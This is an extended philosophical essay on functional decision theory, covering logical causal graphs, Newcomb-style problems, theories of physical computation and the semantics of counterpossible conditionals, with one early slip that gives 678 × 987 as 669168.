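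Once in town, a traveller who follows CDT or EDT compares 999 if she pays with 1,000 if she doesn't, and keeps her money. The driver can tell that she would do this, so he leaves her in the desert. *operationalizing fdt* describes how an FDT agent is supposed to reason instead. She treats herself as setting the node "Does my algorithm pay?" She sets it to "yes" because the driver then rescues her and she pays, for a total of 999, whereas if she set it to "no", he wouldn't rescue her and she would get 0.

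But she is already in town when she reasons like this. How can she count the second option as worth 0 when she can see that the driver has rescued her?

With physical arrows, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so an agent can't have observed any of it before she acts. It therefore makes no difference whether the do-operator means "set the act and keep everything you have observed" or "set the act, forget whatever you know about things downstream of it, and recompute them". On the logical graph, "I am in town" is downstream of "Does my algorithm pay?", because the driver's prediction depends on the algorithm and the rescue depends on the prediction. The agent can observe that she is in town before she decides whether to pay, so the two definitions lead to different decisions, and anyone who wants a logical do-operator has to choose between them.

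She must also decide whether to cut the arrows into the node, as Pearl does. This gives four possible operators, which the post compares by asking whether each would lead the traveller to pay:

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut incoming arrows** | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| **Leave incoming arrows** | Doesn't pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

An agent who keeps her observations could still pay if she had a separate policy of honouring commitments she would have wanted to make earlier. Without such a policy, she would pay only if the operator made her forget her observations. The post leaves open which of the two forgetting operators is better.

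The effect of cutting is easy to miss here, because it is hard to see what could have an arrow *into* a logical fact. A gene might affect which computation a person's brain carries out, but it can't affect what a fully specified computation returns, so the incoming arrows would have to come from other logical facts. For example, an agent's algorithm might test whether a certain large number is prime, and then tend to choose tea if it is and coffee if it isn't. A stranger has promised her $100 if the number is prime. If she leaves the arrow from the number's primality to her algorithm's output in place, choosing tea is evidence that she will get the $100, but if she cuts it, she treats her drink as unrelated to the money. This case has the same structure as the chewing-gum case, with a fact about numbers in place of the gene, and people who disagreed about the gum will probably disagree about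 the tea.

Yudkowsky and Soares get the effect of forgetting in another way. Their graph has a separate node for what the decision function returns on each possible observation. An agent who sees a full box uses that observation only to pick which node to set, the one for "what I do on seeing a full box". She doesn't add "the box is full" to her beliefs before comparing her options. She therefore sets aside more than *operationalizing fdt* requires, since the forgetful traveller in that post sets aside only what lies downstream of her choice and can still update on how much the driver is charging.

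Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for choosing like this is that an agent who does so gets more of what she wants, on average, than one who follows CDT or EDT. They also point out that a CDT traveller, before meeting the driver, would gladly sign a binding promise to pay, because it would save her life. If signing would be rational, they argue, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had signed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that taking both transparent boxes is the rational choice because it guarantees an extra $1,000, and that we have no reason to copy irrational people just because they more often find a million dollars in front of them.

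Forgetting can do an agent much more harm than losing $1,000. In a case that *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses, an agent must choose between two transparent boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right is safe but costs her a little money. She sees a live bomb in Left. The predictor put it there because he expected her to choose Right, and he would have left the box empty if he had expected her to choose Left. He is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends that she take Left even though she can see the bomb there, because if her function returns "Left" on seeing a bomb, then almost certainly no bomb will be there and she will save the money.

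A supporter of FDT can say that people who follow this rule almost never face a bomb. That's true, but it doesn't help someone who does face one, and I think many readers will reasonably take the case as a refutation. The case is an objection to ignoring what one can see, though, and not to logical arrows. An updateless agent with only physical arrows would also choose Left, as long as the predictor had examined her decision rule, while an agent with logical arrows who took her observations into account would choose Right. Someone could therefore accept the objection and still draw an arrow from a shared algorithm to her twin.

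### Determining a fact without changing it

All of these operators treat the agent as setting the output of her decision function, as if more than one output were possible. But a fully specified function with fixed inputs has only one output. If hers returns "one box", it could not have returned "both", just as 678 × 987 could not have been 669168. In what sense does she choose the output?

Yudkowsky grants that an agent can't change the output of a computation. Something changes, he argues, when it has different values at different times, as when an egg is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight. The output of a computation isn't tied to particular times, so it can't change. But in this sense nobody can change the future either, because tomorrow will happen in only one way. When someone resolves to work harder and we say she has changed her future, only our prediction of it has changed.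 Yet we don't conclude that her resolution made no difference. So he proposes that we talk about determining outcomes instead of changing them.

To show that this is more than a change of vocabulary, he imagines an alien author who writes a novel and then has living people act it out. If a character decides to do something that isn't in the book, hidden machines change his mind or get somebody else to do his part. The outcome in that world is fixed *regardless* of what anyone decides. As far as we know, our world has no such machines, so if the outcome here is fixed, it is fixed partly through people's decisions, and they would be mistaken to stop deliberating.

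The same distinction applies to the output of a decision function. The function returns "one box" because it compares the consequences of the two outputs, and one-boxing has the better consequences. The agent's deliberation is that comparison, carried out in her head. She determines the output in the sense that it results from this comparison and nothing settles it without the comparison.

A calculator multiplying 678 by 987 also goes through the steps that lead to the answer, but we would normally say that it finds the product rather than determines it. The agent's case differs because the output of a decision function depends on what would follow from each option, whereas the product doesn't depend on what would follow if it were one number or another. This difference seems to me enough to justify saying that the agent *decides* the output, but not to show that she affects a mathematical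 fact in the way that a person with a hose affects a pavement.

Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematics for *Scientific American*, proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the second box is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a very large number on it. The agent gets $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but she can't test whether it is. The predictor has written down a prime number only if she expects the agent to take that box alone. Gardner remarks that no act of will can make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nothing we do can change our own decisions either. One could also point out that a one-boxer doesn't have to believe she can alter arithmetic. The arrow from her decision function runs to the predictor's choice of which number to write, and whether that number is prime is a separate fact that the agent doesn't change.

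To compare her options, the agent has to imagine her function returning each one, but it can return only one, so all the other imagined worlds are impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this, but replies that she won't know which ones are impossible until she has finished deciding. He argues that a CDT agent who faces an exact copy of herself is in a worse position, because she imagines the same computation returning "defect" in her room and "cooperate" in the next. She can tell that this is impossible before she has decided anything, just as someone who hasn't factored 91 can tell that it isn't prime on some days and composite on others.

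This argument is good when the other party is an exact copy, but much weaker when the other party is a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Such a predictor can make a mistake, so a CDT agent who imagines one isn't contradicting herself, although she may be imagining something unlikely.

### Where the graph comes from

Every calculation above began with a graph that already had the right arrows in it, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. They would like an operator that takes any logical sentence and works out what the world would be like if it were true. It could calculate, for instance, how likely one famous conjecture would be if another were false. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing how each logical variable affects everything else, and they apply Pearl's do-operator to that graph.

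Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with CDT, which also needs a graph to start from. The comparison is only partly fair, because causal decision theorists can explain where their graph comes from. Pearl and others have worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done this for logical structure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory, and they aren't sure it can be solved within Pearl's framework.

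MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT has an "epistemic problem" because we can't run the experiment that would show what an FDT agent needs to know. For a CDT agent, we could in principle find many similar agents facing the same choice, assign each an act at random, and record how they fare. For an FDT agent, we would have to assign outputs at random to a mathematical function.

In practice, people draw the arrows by judgement. For example, Yudkowsky considers a predictor who uses a good but imperfect model of an agent, Andy. He draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction because changing Andy's computation would lead the predictor to change her model, while changing her model would not affect Andy. The reasoning is sensible, but he calls it "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that graphs like these are the wrong way to represent uncertainty about related mathematical propositions.

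Two people can accept the same formula and the same payoffs but give an FDT agent opposite advice because they have drawn different graphs. Suppose the agent is playing the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger who thinks a lot like her but isn't a copy. If she draws an arrow from her own decision function to the stranger's choice, she will cooperate, and she may get 0 if she is wrong about the stranger. If she leaves the arrow out, she will defect, and if the stranger is in fact running her algorithm, they will each get 1 when they could have had 2.

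## Does the mathematical fact fix what the machine does, or the machine fix which fact matters?

A functional decision theorist playing against her twin draws arrows from the output of her decision function to both players' acts, and none in the other direction. An experimenter could check the direction of an arrow between rain and wet pavements by setting each variable in turn and seeing whether the other changes. We can do only half of this check for a decision function and a player's body, or for the product of two numbers and the screen that displays it, because we can change the physical thing but not the mathematical fact.

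If someone smashes the calculator in Mongolia, its screen goes blank, but 678 × 987 is still 669186 and the screen on Neptune still shows it. If someone rewires the Mongolian calculator to flash 111111 whatever anyone types, the product and the Neptune screen still don't change. The graph should therefore have no arrow from either screen to the product or to the other screen, so *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* puts the ideal result of the computation at the top, with the physical results as its children.

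But the test supports only part of that picture. A fact that no machine can change might also have no effect on any machine, so the case for the outgoing arrows still depends on the correlation in the reasoner's beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the node at the top. They note in a footnote that one could simply say the two decision-makers depend on each other, and that they posit a shared logical object "only to simplify exposition".

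### The reverse view

In online debates about subjunctive dependence, some critics argue that it gets the direction of explanation backwards. Electrical and chemical events in the agent's brain move her hand towards one box, and they would do so even if nobody had ever thought of a function. To get her "decision function", we have to ask what her brain would do given each input and write down the answers. On this view, her behaviour fixes the function, and anyone who explains her behaviour by the function mistakes a description of it for its cause.

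The critics also point to how calculators and brains came about. A calculator's designers started with multiplication and looked for circuits that would carry it out, so in a loose sense the arithmetic came first. But evolution and upbringing built the agent's brain without starting from a decision function to implement.

An example from Yudkowsky and Soares weakens the historical argument. If we found two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe, we might suspect that humans and aliens had independently discovered the axioms of arithmetic. Two species might arrive at the same theory of rational choice in the same way. Mathematical structure would then help to explain why they converged, though Yudkowsky and Soares add that the relationship need not be causal. The example explains why two species would build similar machines, but our question is why one machine shows 669186.

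### What a function returns and which function a machine computes

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. One question is what value a function has for a given input, and the other is which function a particular machine computes. Suppose an engineer rewires a calculator so that its multiplication key adds, and someone then types 678 × 987.

| What the engineer does | 678 × 987 | 678 + 987 | Function the machine computes | Screen |
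|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 669186 | 1665 | multiplication | 669186 |
| Makes the × key add | 669186 | 1665 | addition | 1665 |
| Smashes the machine | 669186 | 1665 | none | blank |

The product and the sum are the same in every row. The engineer changes which function the machine computes, and so which of these two facts the screen reflects. Similarly, turning a radio's dial changes which station you hear but not what any station is broadcasting.

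One graph can represent all this. It has a physical node for the wiring and logical nodes for the product and the sum, and all three have arrows to the screen. The factory and the engineer have arrows to the wiring, but nothing physical has an arrow to the product or the sum. "The machine's function" did change when the engineer rewired it, but only in the sense that the tallest person in a room changes when a basketball player walks in, without anyone growing.

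So the critics are right that physics determines which function a brain computes, but it doesn't follow that physics determines what that function returns. They can still object that if "her function" means only a list of what she does in each situation, then "she took one box because her function returns 'one box'" is empty. It means only that she took one box because she is someone who takes one box.

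To explain anything, we have to identify the function without first looking at its output. For a calculator, we can do this with the word "multiplication." For a person, we might do it with a full description of how her neurons connect, because someone could learn from it which computation her brain was about to carry out without learning the result. When we have neither a name for the function nor a description of the mechanism, the critics' complaint seems correct.

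The distinction also affects what an FDT agent should imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of their theory in which she asks "What if I used a different function?" instead of "What if my function returned something else?" The variant is meant to avoid imagining something impossible, since she could have had a different brain but her function could not have had a different output. But if she imagines replacing only her own function, the predictor's model of her still computes the old one, so the prediction doesn't change, just as rewiring the calculator in Mongolia doesn't affect the one on Neptune. To change the prediction too, she must imagine that everyone who models her old function gets the new function's answers, which again means imagining the old function returning something it doesn't return.

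### Can a rock multiply?

All of this assumes there is a fact about which function a machine computes. On Putnam's simple mapping account, a machine implements a computation as long as its states pair up with the computation's, step by step. Putnam later argued that almost any object would pass this test for almost any computation, as Shagrir (2022) explains in *The Nature of Physical Computation*.

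Suppose an abstract machine has two states, P and Q, and runs through the sequence PQPQPQP. Let p0 to p6 be the complete physical states of a rock at each minute from 12:00 to 12:06. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same complete state twice. If we define state *a* as "p0 or p2 or p4 or p6" and state *b* as "p1 or p3 or p5", the rock goes through the sequence *abababa*. If we then pair *a* with P and *b* with Q, the rock changes state whenever the machine does, and therefore implements the machine. By grouping the physical states differently, we could make the same rock run through PQRPQRP.

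John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Searle gave no proof, but Shagrir reports that Jack Copeland later constructed one. In Copeland's proof, the parts of the wall that serve as the computer's memory can be in different places at different times.

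If Putnam and Searle were right, logical nodes would be useless, because the node for 678 × 987 would have an arrow to every rock and wall. An agent who supposed that her decision function returned "one box" would also have to suppose that the walls around her had changed to match.

Putnam's proof covers only machines without inputs or outputs, and Shagrir notes that it doesn't extend straightforwardly to machines that have them. If we require particular physical inputs and outputs, such as keys and a screen, we can rule out a rock. But this requirement doesn't help with a predictor's mental model of an agent, which has no keys or screen of its own.

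A better reply considers the reasoner who hasn't done the multiplication. Suppose she labels a rock's present state "678 × 987" and its state a minute later "669186". On the simple mapping account, the rock has multiplied the two numbers. But she could just as easily have labeled the later state "669168", and she would need to know the product already to tell which label is right. So she can learn what the screen on Neptune shows from the calculator in Mongolia, but not from the rock. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* similarly argues that by Putnam's method, a list of whole numbers could "implement" any computation if step N were paired with the number N, but that this pairing only lists the steps.

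This reply should satisfy someone who draws the arrow only to organise her beliefs, since she would have no reason to draw one to the rock. Someone who thinks the arrow describes the world also needs a condition that calculators meet and rocks don't, regardless of what anyone knows.

### Stricter conditions

One popular condition concerns what the object would have done in other circumstances. If someone had typed 679 instead of 678, a working calculator would have shown 670173. A rock doesn't meet this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rock warming in the morning sun, its successive temperatures paired with the states of an alternating machine. If we brought the rock to one of those temperatures in the evening, it might not go on to the next. Even in the morning, one temperature doesn't cause the next, because the sun causes the warming.

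Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails, but that it shows we need a better account of implementation. In Chalmers's account, the earlier physical state must cause the later one, and separate parts of the abstract machine must correspond to separate parts of the physical one. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responds with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited period, every open physical system implements the *trace* of an automaton, which is the sequence of states in one run.

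That claim may trouble people who think a mind is a kind of computation, but logical causality requires more than a trace. Suppose a sign painter picks six digits at random and happens to paint 669186 on a door. The sign agrees with both calculators. But a reasoner who knew how the painter chose the digits wouldn't treat the sign as evidence about the product, and she would expect the sign to stay the same if the calculators' keys had been different. The counterfactual condition correctly puts an arrow from the product to the calculators but not to the sign.

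Causal and counterfactual conditions still allow almost everything to compute something, and some philosophers want stricter ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Anderson and Piccinini (2024) require a physical state to be exactly as informative about the rest of the computation as the computational state it is paired with. The warming rock fails because we can tell from its temperature whether the alternating machine is at 0 for the first time or the second, which we can't tell from "0" alone. Piccinini has also argued that a computing system must be a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing such states according to a rule. Shagrir holds that no purely structural condition is enough. On his view, a stomach may implement some formalism but doesn't compute, because its states don't represent anything.

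These accounts disagree about faulty machines, and the disagreement affects which causal graph we should draw. Suppose a cosmic ray strikes a calculator and it shows 669187. On the causal account, it has correctly computed some other function. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, it has failed to compute the product. Yudkowsky was torn between two graphs for his unreliable calculators. In the graph that fits Piccinini's account, a single right answer has error-prone effects. In the one that fits the causal account, a physical fault changes which mathematical fact determines what the screen shows. Until we have a theory of implementation, it is hard to say which graph is correct.

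### Calculators that differ only by a sign

Even strict conditions may let one device compute several functions at once. For example, an electronic gate might give a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Nothing inside the gate makes one reading better than the other. Shagrir calls this simultaneous implementation and argues from it that what a device computes depends partly on what its states represent.

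The philosopher William MacAskill uses a similar ambiguity against functional decision theory (FDT) in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Asked for 6288 + 1048, the first shows 7336 and the second shows –7336. If the foreign sign means what ours means, the second machine adds and then reverses the sign of the answer, so the machines run different algorithms. If a minus sign marks positive numbers in that country, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes and no further fact about whether they "really" run the same algorithm. If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor who simulates an agent is running the agent's algorithm, and FDT doesn't settle whether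 the agent should take one box.

Defenders reply that the foreign calculator depends on the sum either way. At worst it computes the ordinary calculator's function and then adds a minus sign, so both screens depend on a shared step. A critic can say instead that the ordinary calculator computes the foreign function and then removes the sign. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the defenders' reply. A reasoner who sees –7336 on the foreign screen can conclude that the ordinary one shows 7336, whichever function she treats as basic and whatever people in that country mean by a minus sign. Likewise, it makes no difference whether the predictor's notes record a simulated agent's one-boxing as a 1 or a 0, as long as the predictor puts the money in the box when the simulation takes one box.

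So the calculator example is a weak objection, but MacAskill's general worry remains. Reversing a sign is a trivial translation, whereas reading a product off Putnam's rock takes a "translation" that does the whole multiplication. Many cases fall in between, and there is no agreed rule for how much work the translation may do. MacAskill also imagines that some process in the US economy happens to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. When the agent supposes that her algorithm returns something else, she would have to suppose that the economy changes too, which seems irrelevant to her choice. On a strict account of implementation, such a coincidence would be extraordinarily unlikely, because the economy would have to respond to every change of input as her decision procedure does. If it did, a defender of FDT would have to accept that the agent should suppose the economy changes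 too, just as she should for a stranger who happens to run the same algorithm.

### Inexact copies and shallow predictors

Newcomb's predictor is rarely an exact copy of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares say the predictor has an accurate mental representation of the agent's decision function, which gives the agent something like a twin inside the predictor's mind. They accept that the representation may contain errors, but argue that errors weaken the dependence without eliminating it, as they do with unreliable calculators.

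MacAskill objects that most predictors wouldn't use a representation of the agent's algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She might have seen how the agent chose before, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to tempt the agent into taking it. Such a predictor can do better than chance without running anything like the agent's algorithm. FDT would then treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes, although the case for one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the predictor worked.

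These cases differ from one another. If the predictor goes by earlier choices, an arrow from the agent's function can still reach the prediction. Suppose the predictor looks at a hundred earlier games and fills the box if the agent took one box in more than half of them. If the agent used the same decision function in those games, its output fixed her earlier choices, and those choices physically caused the prediction. (This works less well if she has learned from the earlier games, because her function now has a different input.)

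The Scottish case may have no arrow, but it isn't obvious that it should have one. If the agent knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor looks only at nationality, she already knows what is in the box. Her choice gives her no evidence about it, so even an EDT agent would take both boxes. The correlation matters to an EDT agent only if she is unsure how the predictor works or which group she belongs to. MacAskill notes that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing in such cases, but he thinks the theory would then lose much of its initial motivation.

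He also argues that FDT's advice would change too abruptly. He describes a series of physical processes, each slightly more sophisticated than the last, that starts with something like a gene and ends with a full predictor. At some point in the series FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and it seems implausible that a tiny physical difference could matter so much.

Part of the answer is that the switch needn't involve a jump in value. Suppose the agent gives a probability of *s* to the process really computing her function, so that its prediction matches her choice. Otherwise the box is full with probability *r*, whatever she does. Her expected payoffs are:

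One box: *s* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *s*) × *r* × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − *s*) × *r* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms with *r* are the same in both lines, so one-boxing is better when *s* is more than 0.001. The advice switches there, but the difference in expected value between the two options passes smoothly through zero. Every theory that compares expected values has switches like this. (If the process is otherwise a coin toss, *s* = 0.001 makes the prediction right 50.05% of the time, which is the usual threshold for Newcomb's problem.) MacAskill's deeper objection remains, because *s* is the probability that the process computes her function, and he doubts that there is any fact about whether it does.

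Partial copying also makes an agent easier to exploit. A comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a prisoner's dilemma between programs. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. Some programs follow timeless decision theory and assign equal probability to facing a program like themselves and facing one that follows CDT. If such a program cooperates, only programs like it will do the same, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Its expected payoff from defecting is 1, so it cooperates. Anyone who enters a CDT program against it therefore gets 6, whereas a cooperative program would get 5. Yudkowsky replied that his original theory was for simpler cases, in which the other party's behaviour follows directly from the agent's own.

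Some predictors reason about an agent without running her algorithm in any form. They resemble a simple device that multiplies only the last digits of two numbers. Given 678 and 987, it shows 6, which is the last digit of their product, without computing the product itself. Similarly, a predictor might prove from an agent's source code that she will take one box, without going through her deliberations. This falls outside Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence, because the predictor's search for a proof is a different function from the agent's. To connect the two functions, the graph needs an arrow from one logical fact to another. We can't learn which way that arrow should point by smashing machines, since there is a mathematical fact at both ends.

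### When an event picks the input

Ordinary causal graphs avoid loops easily, because effects come after their causes. With logical nodes, time order no longer rules loops out. In the post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the agent's present act and the predictor's past act are both "logical-causal descendants" of one computation. So we have to check that influence can't travel from a logical node to the past and then back to the same node.

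Influence appears to run both ways in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent's decision function takes what she sees as its input. If a single node represents the function's output, that node influences the prediction, the prediction determines whether the box is full, and whether the box is full affects the function's output. The graph has a loop, so the usual rules for causal graphs don't apply to it.

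The mistake is to let a physical event change a logical node. Yudkowsky and Soares's graph has separate nodes for the function's output given a full box and its output given an empty one, so seeing a full box changes neither output. It only determines which one the agent acts on, just as the engineer's wiring determined which arithmetical fact the screen displayed. This removes the loop, because the prediction depends on the output for a full box, the contents of the box depend on the prediction, and the agent's act depends on the contents and both outputs.

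This makes the graph much larger. A calculator that multiplies any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 would need a million logical nodes, with the keystrokes selecting one of them. In practice, people draw only the nodes that matter to the problem.

Splitting nodes by input doesn't help when two computations refer to each other. Suppose program A starts by running program B, and B starts by running A. Neither finishes, so neither has an output for a node to represent. If each instead searches for a proof about the other, both may finish, but then each output seems to depend on the other. Yudkowsky mentions a related puzzle about bargaining between such agents, where it is unclear "who acts first", and calls it an open problem. Removing this loop would require a way to order the logical facts themselves, since no keystroke or full box is responsible for it.

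## What would follow if a calculation had come out differently?

An FDT agent who compares two outputs of her decision function has to imagine at least one that it can't return. She needs sentences such as "If my function returned 'both', I would get $1,000". Philosophers use "counterfactual" for a sentence about what would be true if things were different, and "counterpossible" for a counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, all counterpossibles are true, so she can't use them to compare her options.

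### Closest possible worlds

The standard theory comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who published versions of it in 1968 and 1973. It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. To evaluate "If the battery had been flat, the screen would have been blank", we consider the worlds where the battery was flat and everything else is as much like our world as that allows. If the screen is blank in all of them, the sentence is true. In general:

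"If A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds.

Now let A be "678 × 987 is 669168". A holds in no possible world, and a claim about all the members of an empty collection is true because it has no exceptions. Kocurek's survey *Counterpossibles* gives the example that all the zebras in his office are wearing pants, which is true because there are no zebras there. In the same way, it is true that if the product were 669168, both calculators would show 669168, and also true that if it were 669168, both would show 111111. The view that all such conditionals are true is known as vacuism.

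The result doesn't depend on how we measure closeness. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson derives it from a weaker assumption, that the truth of "If A were so, B would be so" depends only on which of the worlds where A holds are also worlds where B holds. If A holds in no world, there are no such worlds for any B, so the counterfactuals that begin with A are either all true or all false. One of them is "If A were so, A would be so", which is surely true, so they are all true.

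Suppose an FDT agent is 90% sure that her function returns "one box". If it does, then "both" is an impossible output, and every sentence that begins "If my function returned 'both'" is true. She should therefore be at least 90% sure that she would get $1,000 if it returned "both", at least 90% sure that she would get ten million dollars, and at least 90% sure that she would lose her house. None of these conclusions is more useful to her than the others. Treating all counterpossibles as false, a view Kocurek calls absurdism, wouldn't help, because she would then have to be 90% sure that each of these sentences was false. A CDT agent doesn't have this problem because she considers acts, and a person could physically take either one box or both.

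### Williamson's defence

Williamson thinks we should accept vacuism anyway, and some of his reasons come from mathematics. Mathematicians often prove that something is impossible by supposing it and deriving an absurdity. To show that there is no largest prime, suppose that *p* is the largest, and multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to *p*. Every prime divides the result, so no prime divides the next number up. Hence:

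- If *p* were the largest prime, that next number would be prime.
- If *p* were the largest prime, that next number would be composite, because it is bigger than *p*.

The proof needs both sentences, although they contradict each other about what would follow if there were a largest prime. A theory that made one of them false, to give a tidier picture of such a world, would imply that a good proof is bad.

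He also argues that ordinary counterfactuals are about things, not our descriptions of them. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, so if the Moon would explode along with Hesperus, it would explode along with Phosphorus. It would be odd if counterfactuals stopped working this way whenever the "if" part was impossible. But "678 × 987" and "669186" also stand for the same number. If we can swap them, supposing that 678 × 987 is 669168 means supposing that 669186 is 669168, and it is hard to see what a calculator would show then.

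Williamson argues that many counterpossibles seem false because we rely on a rule of thumb. When two outcomes are incompatible, we treat "If A, then the first" and "If A, then the second" as incompatible too, so once we accept one we reject the other. This rule works whenever A is possible but misleads us when A is impossible. People make a similar mistake when they feel that "Every unicorn is hornless" must be false, although there are no unicorns to make it false.

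One of Williamson's examples is "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be divisible by 3 as well". Most people reject this, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were one too, 3 would divide their difference, 1, and therefore every number, including 290. On his account, we accept whichever answer we reach first and stop looking. This should worry anyone who hopes to use such sentences to make decisions, since a decision could depend on which of two valid arguments happened to be shorter.

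### Counterpossibles that seem false

Williamson's opponents point to pairs of sentences in which only one seems true. *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, a reply to him, takes one such pair from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Later mathematicians proved that this is impossible. It seems plainly true that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and plainly false that they would have.

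A rule of thumb could explain that reaction, but Kocurek doubts that it explains enough. He reports an objection from Francesco Berto and colleagues. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" sound fine together, though anyone following the rule would reject one of them. Williamson can say that we sometimes override the rule, but Kocurek replies that it is then hard to see what could count as evidence against the account. He adds that many philosophers still judge some counterpossibles false when they know that the "if" part is impossible, though they have no trouble with the unicorn example.

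Scientists seem to need some counterpossibles to be false as well. *Counterparts and Counterpossibles* (Hicks, 2022) gives the example of treating water as a continuous fluid, with no gaps. Many philosophers think that water is H₂O by its nature, and so couldn't have been continuous. Yet the equations for a continuous fluid describe real waves well, because real water behaves much as it would if it were continuous. If every claim about how water would behave if it were continuous were true, these equations would have no advantage over any others. Hicks explains such cases without appealing to impossible worlds, by letting a different but similar property play the part of water. He says his method doesn't obviously extend to mathematics.

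The disagreement is partly about purpose. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime wants to refute the supposition, so she holds the rest of mathematics fixed and looks for a contradiction. An agent who supposes that her function returns "both" wants to know how much money she would get. Williamson distrusts replies of this kind, because one could escape almost any valid argument by appealing to a change of context. His warning is fair, but the agent still can't use vacuism to work out how much she would get.

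### Which impossible world is closest?

Nolan and others add impossible worlds to the Lewis-Stalnaker theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* defines these as worlds that are not possible even in the broadest sense. The counterfactual "if A were true, B would be true" is then true if B holds in all the closest worlds where A holds, whether or not those worlds are possible. For example, in the closest world where Hobbes squares the circle, children in South America know nothing about it.

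Most philosophers who use possible worlds think of them as something like sets of sentences, and a set of sentences can include a false equation such as "678 × 987 = 669168". Philosophers were already using possible worlds to analyse meaning, knowledge and causation, as Berto and Jago recount in *Impossible Worlds*, so adding impossible ones is a modest extension.

The number of impossible worlds, each a set of sentences, is a problem for the theory. In one, the product is 669168 on both Earth and Neptune. In another, it is 669168 in Mongolia and 669186 on Neptune. In a third, it is 669168 everywhere and calculators are made of cheese. The theory gives sensible answers only if the first world is closer to ours than the other two.

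Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno made one of the few detailed proposals for measuring how close a world is. They first count the sentences in each world that conflict with the background facts that matter in the context, and the world with fewer conflicts is closer. If two worlds tie, the closer one preserves more of the implications that a speaker could work out by reasoning alone. Williamson objects that a count is little use when both worlds contain infinitely many sentences. *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* shows that the proposal has other consequences that Brogaard and Salerno did not anticipate and that lead to a counterintuitive result.

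It is also unclear how impossible worlds compare with possible ones. Nolan discussed a rule that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. Kocurek describes a counterexample from David Vander Laan, in which a graduate student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. Consider this sentence:

If this program were to print "Contradiction!", the axioms would be consistent.

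The sentence sounds false, since we are supposing that the program does what its author wrote it to do. But if the axioms are in fact consistent, the program could print the word only by malfunctioning. Worlds where it malfunctions are possible, and the axioms are consistent in all of them, so the sentence is true under Nolan's rule.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Suppose the agent's function returns "one box", so the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. In the closest possible world where she takes both boxes, her hand slips, the prediction is unchanged, and she gets $1,001,000. In an impossible world where her function returns "both", the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000. Anyone who counts every possible world as closer than any impossible one will therefore side with CDT, because they treat the choice to take both boxes as a malfunction.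 An FDT agent considers what would happen if her function returned something else, so she still has to decide which impossible world is closest.

### The wrong product

It is easier to see what she has to decide by working through the arithmetic. Someone who multiplies 678 by 987 on paper finds three partial products and adds them:

678 × 7 = 4746

678 × 80 = 54240

678 × 900 = 610200

4746 + 54240 + 610200 = 669186

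Suppose the answer were 669168. The total is now 18 too high, so something above it must give way. We could lower the first partial product to 4728, or keep all three and suppose that 4746 + 54240 is 58968 instead of 58986. Or we could leave every line of the working alone and change only the final product, in which case long multiplication no longer gives the right answer for these two numbers. The three choices make different predictions about calculators that nobody has asked to multiply 678 by 987:

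| What gives way | Screen for 678 × 987 | Screen for 678 × 7 | Screen for 4746 + 54240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 669186 | 4746 | 58986 |
| The first partial product | 669168 | 4728 | 58986 |
| The addition | 669168 | 4746 | 58968 |
| Only the final product | 669168 | 4746 | 58986 |

A person who had bet on the third screen would want to know which row to use, and she couldn't tell from "Suppose the product were 669168."

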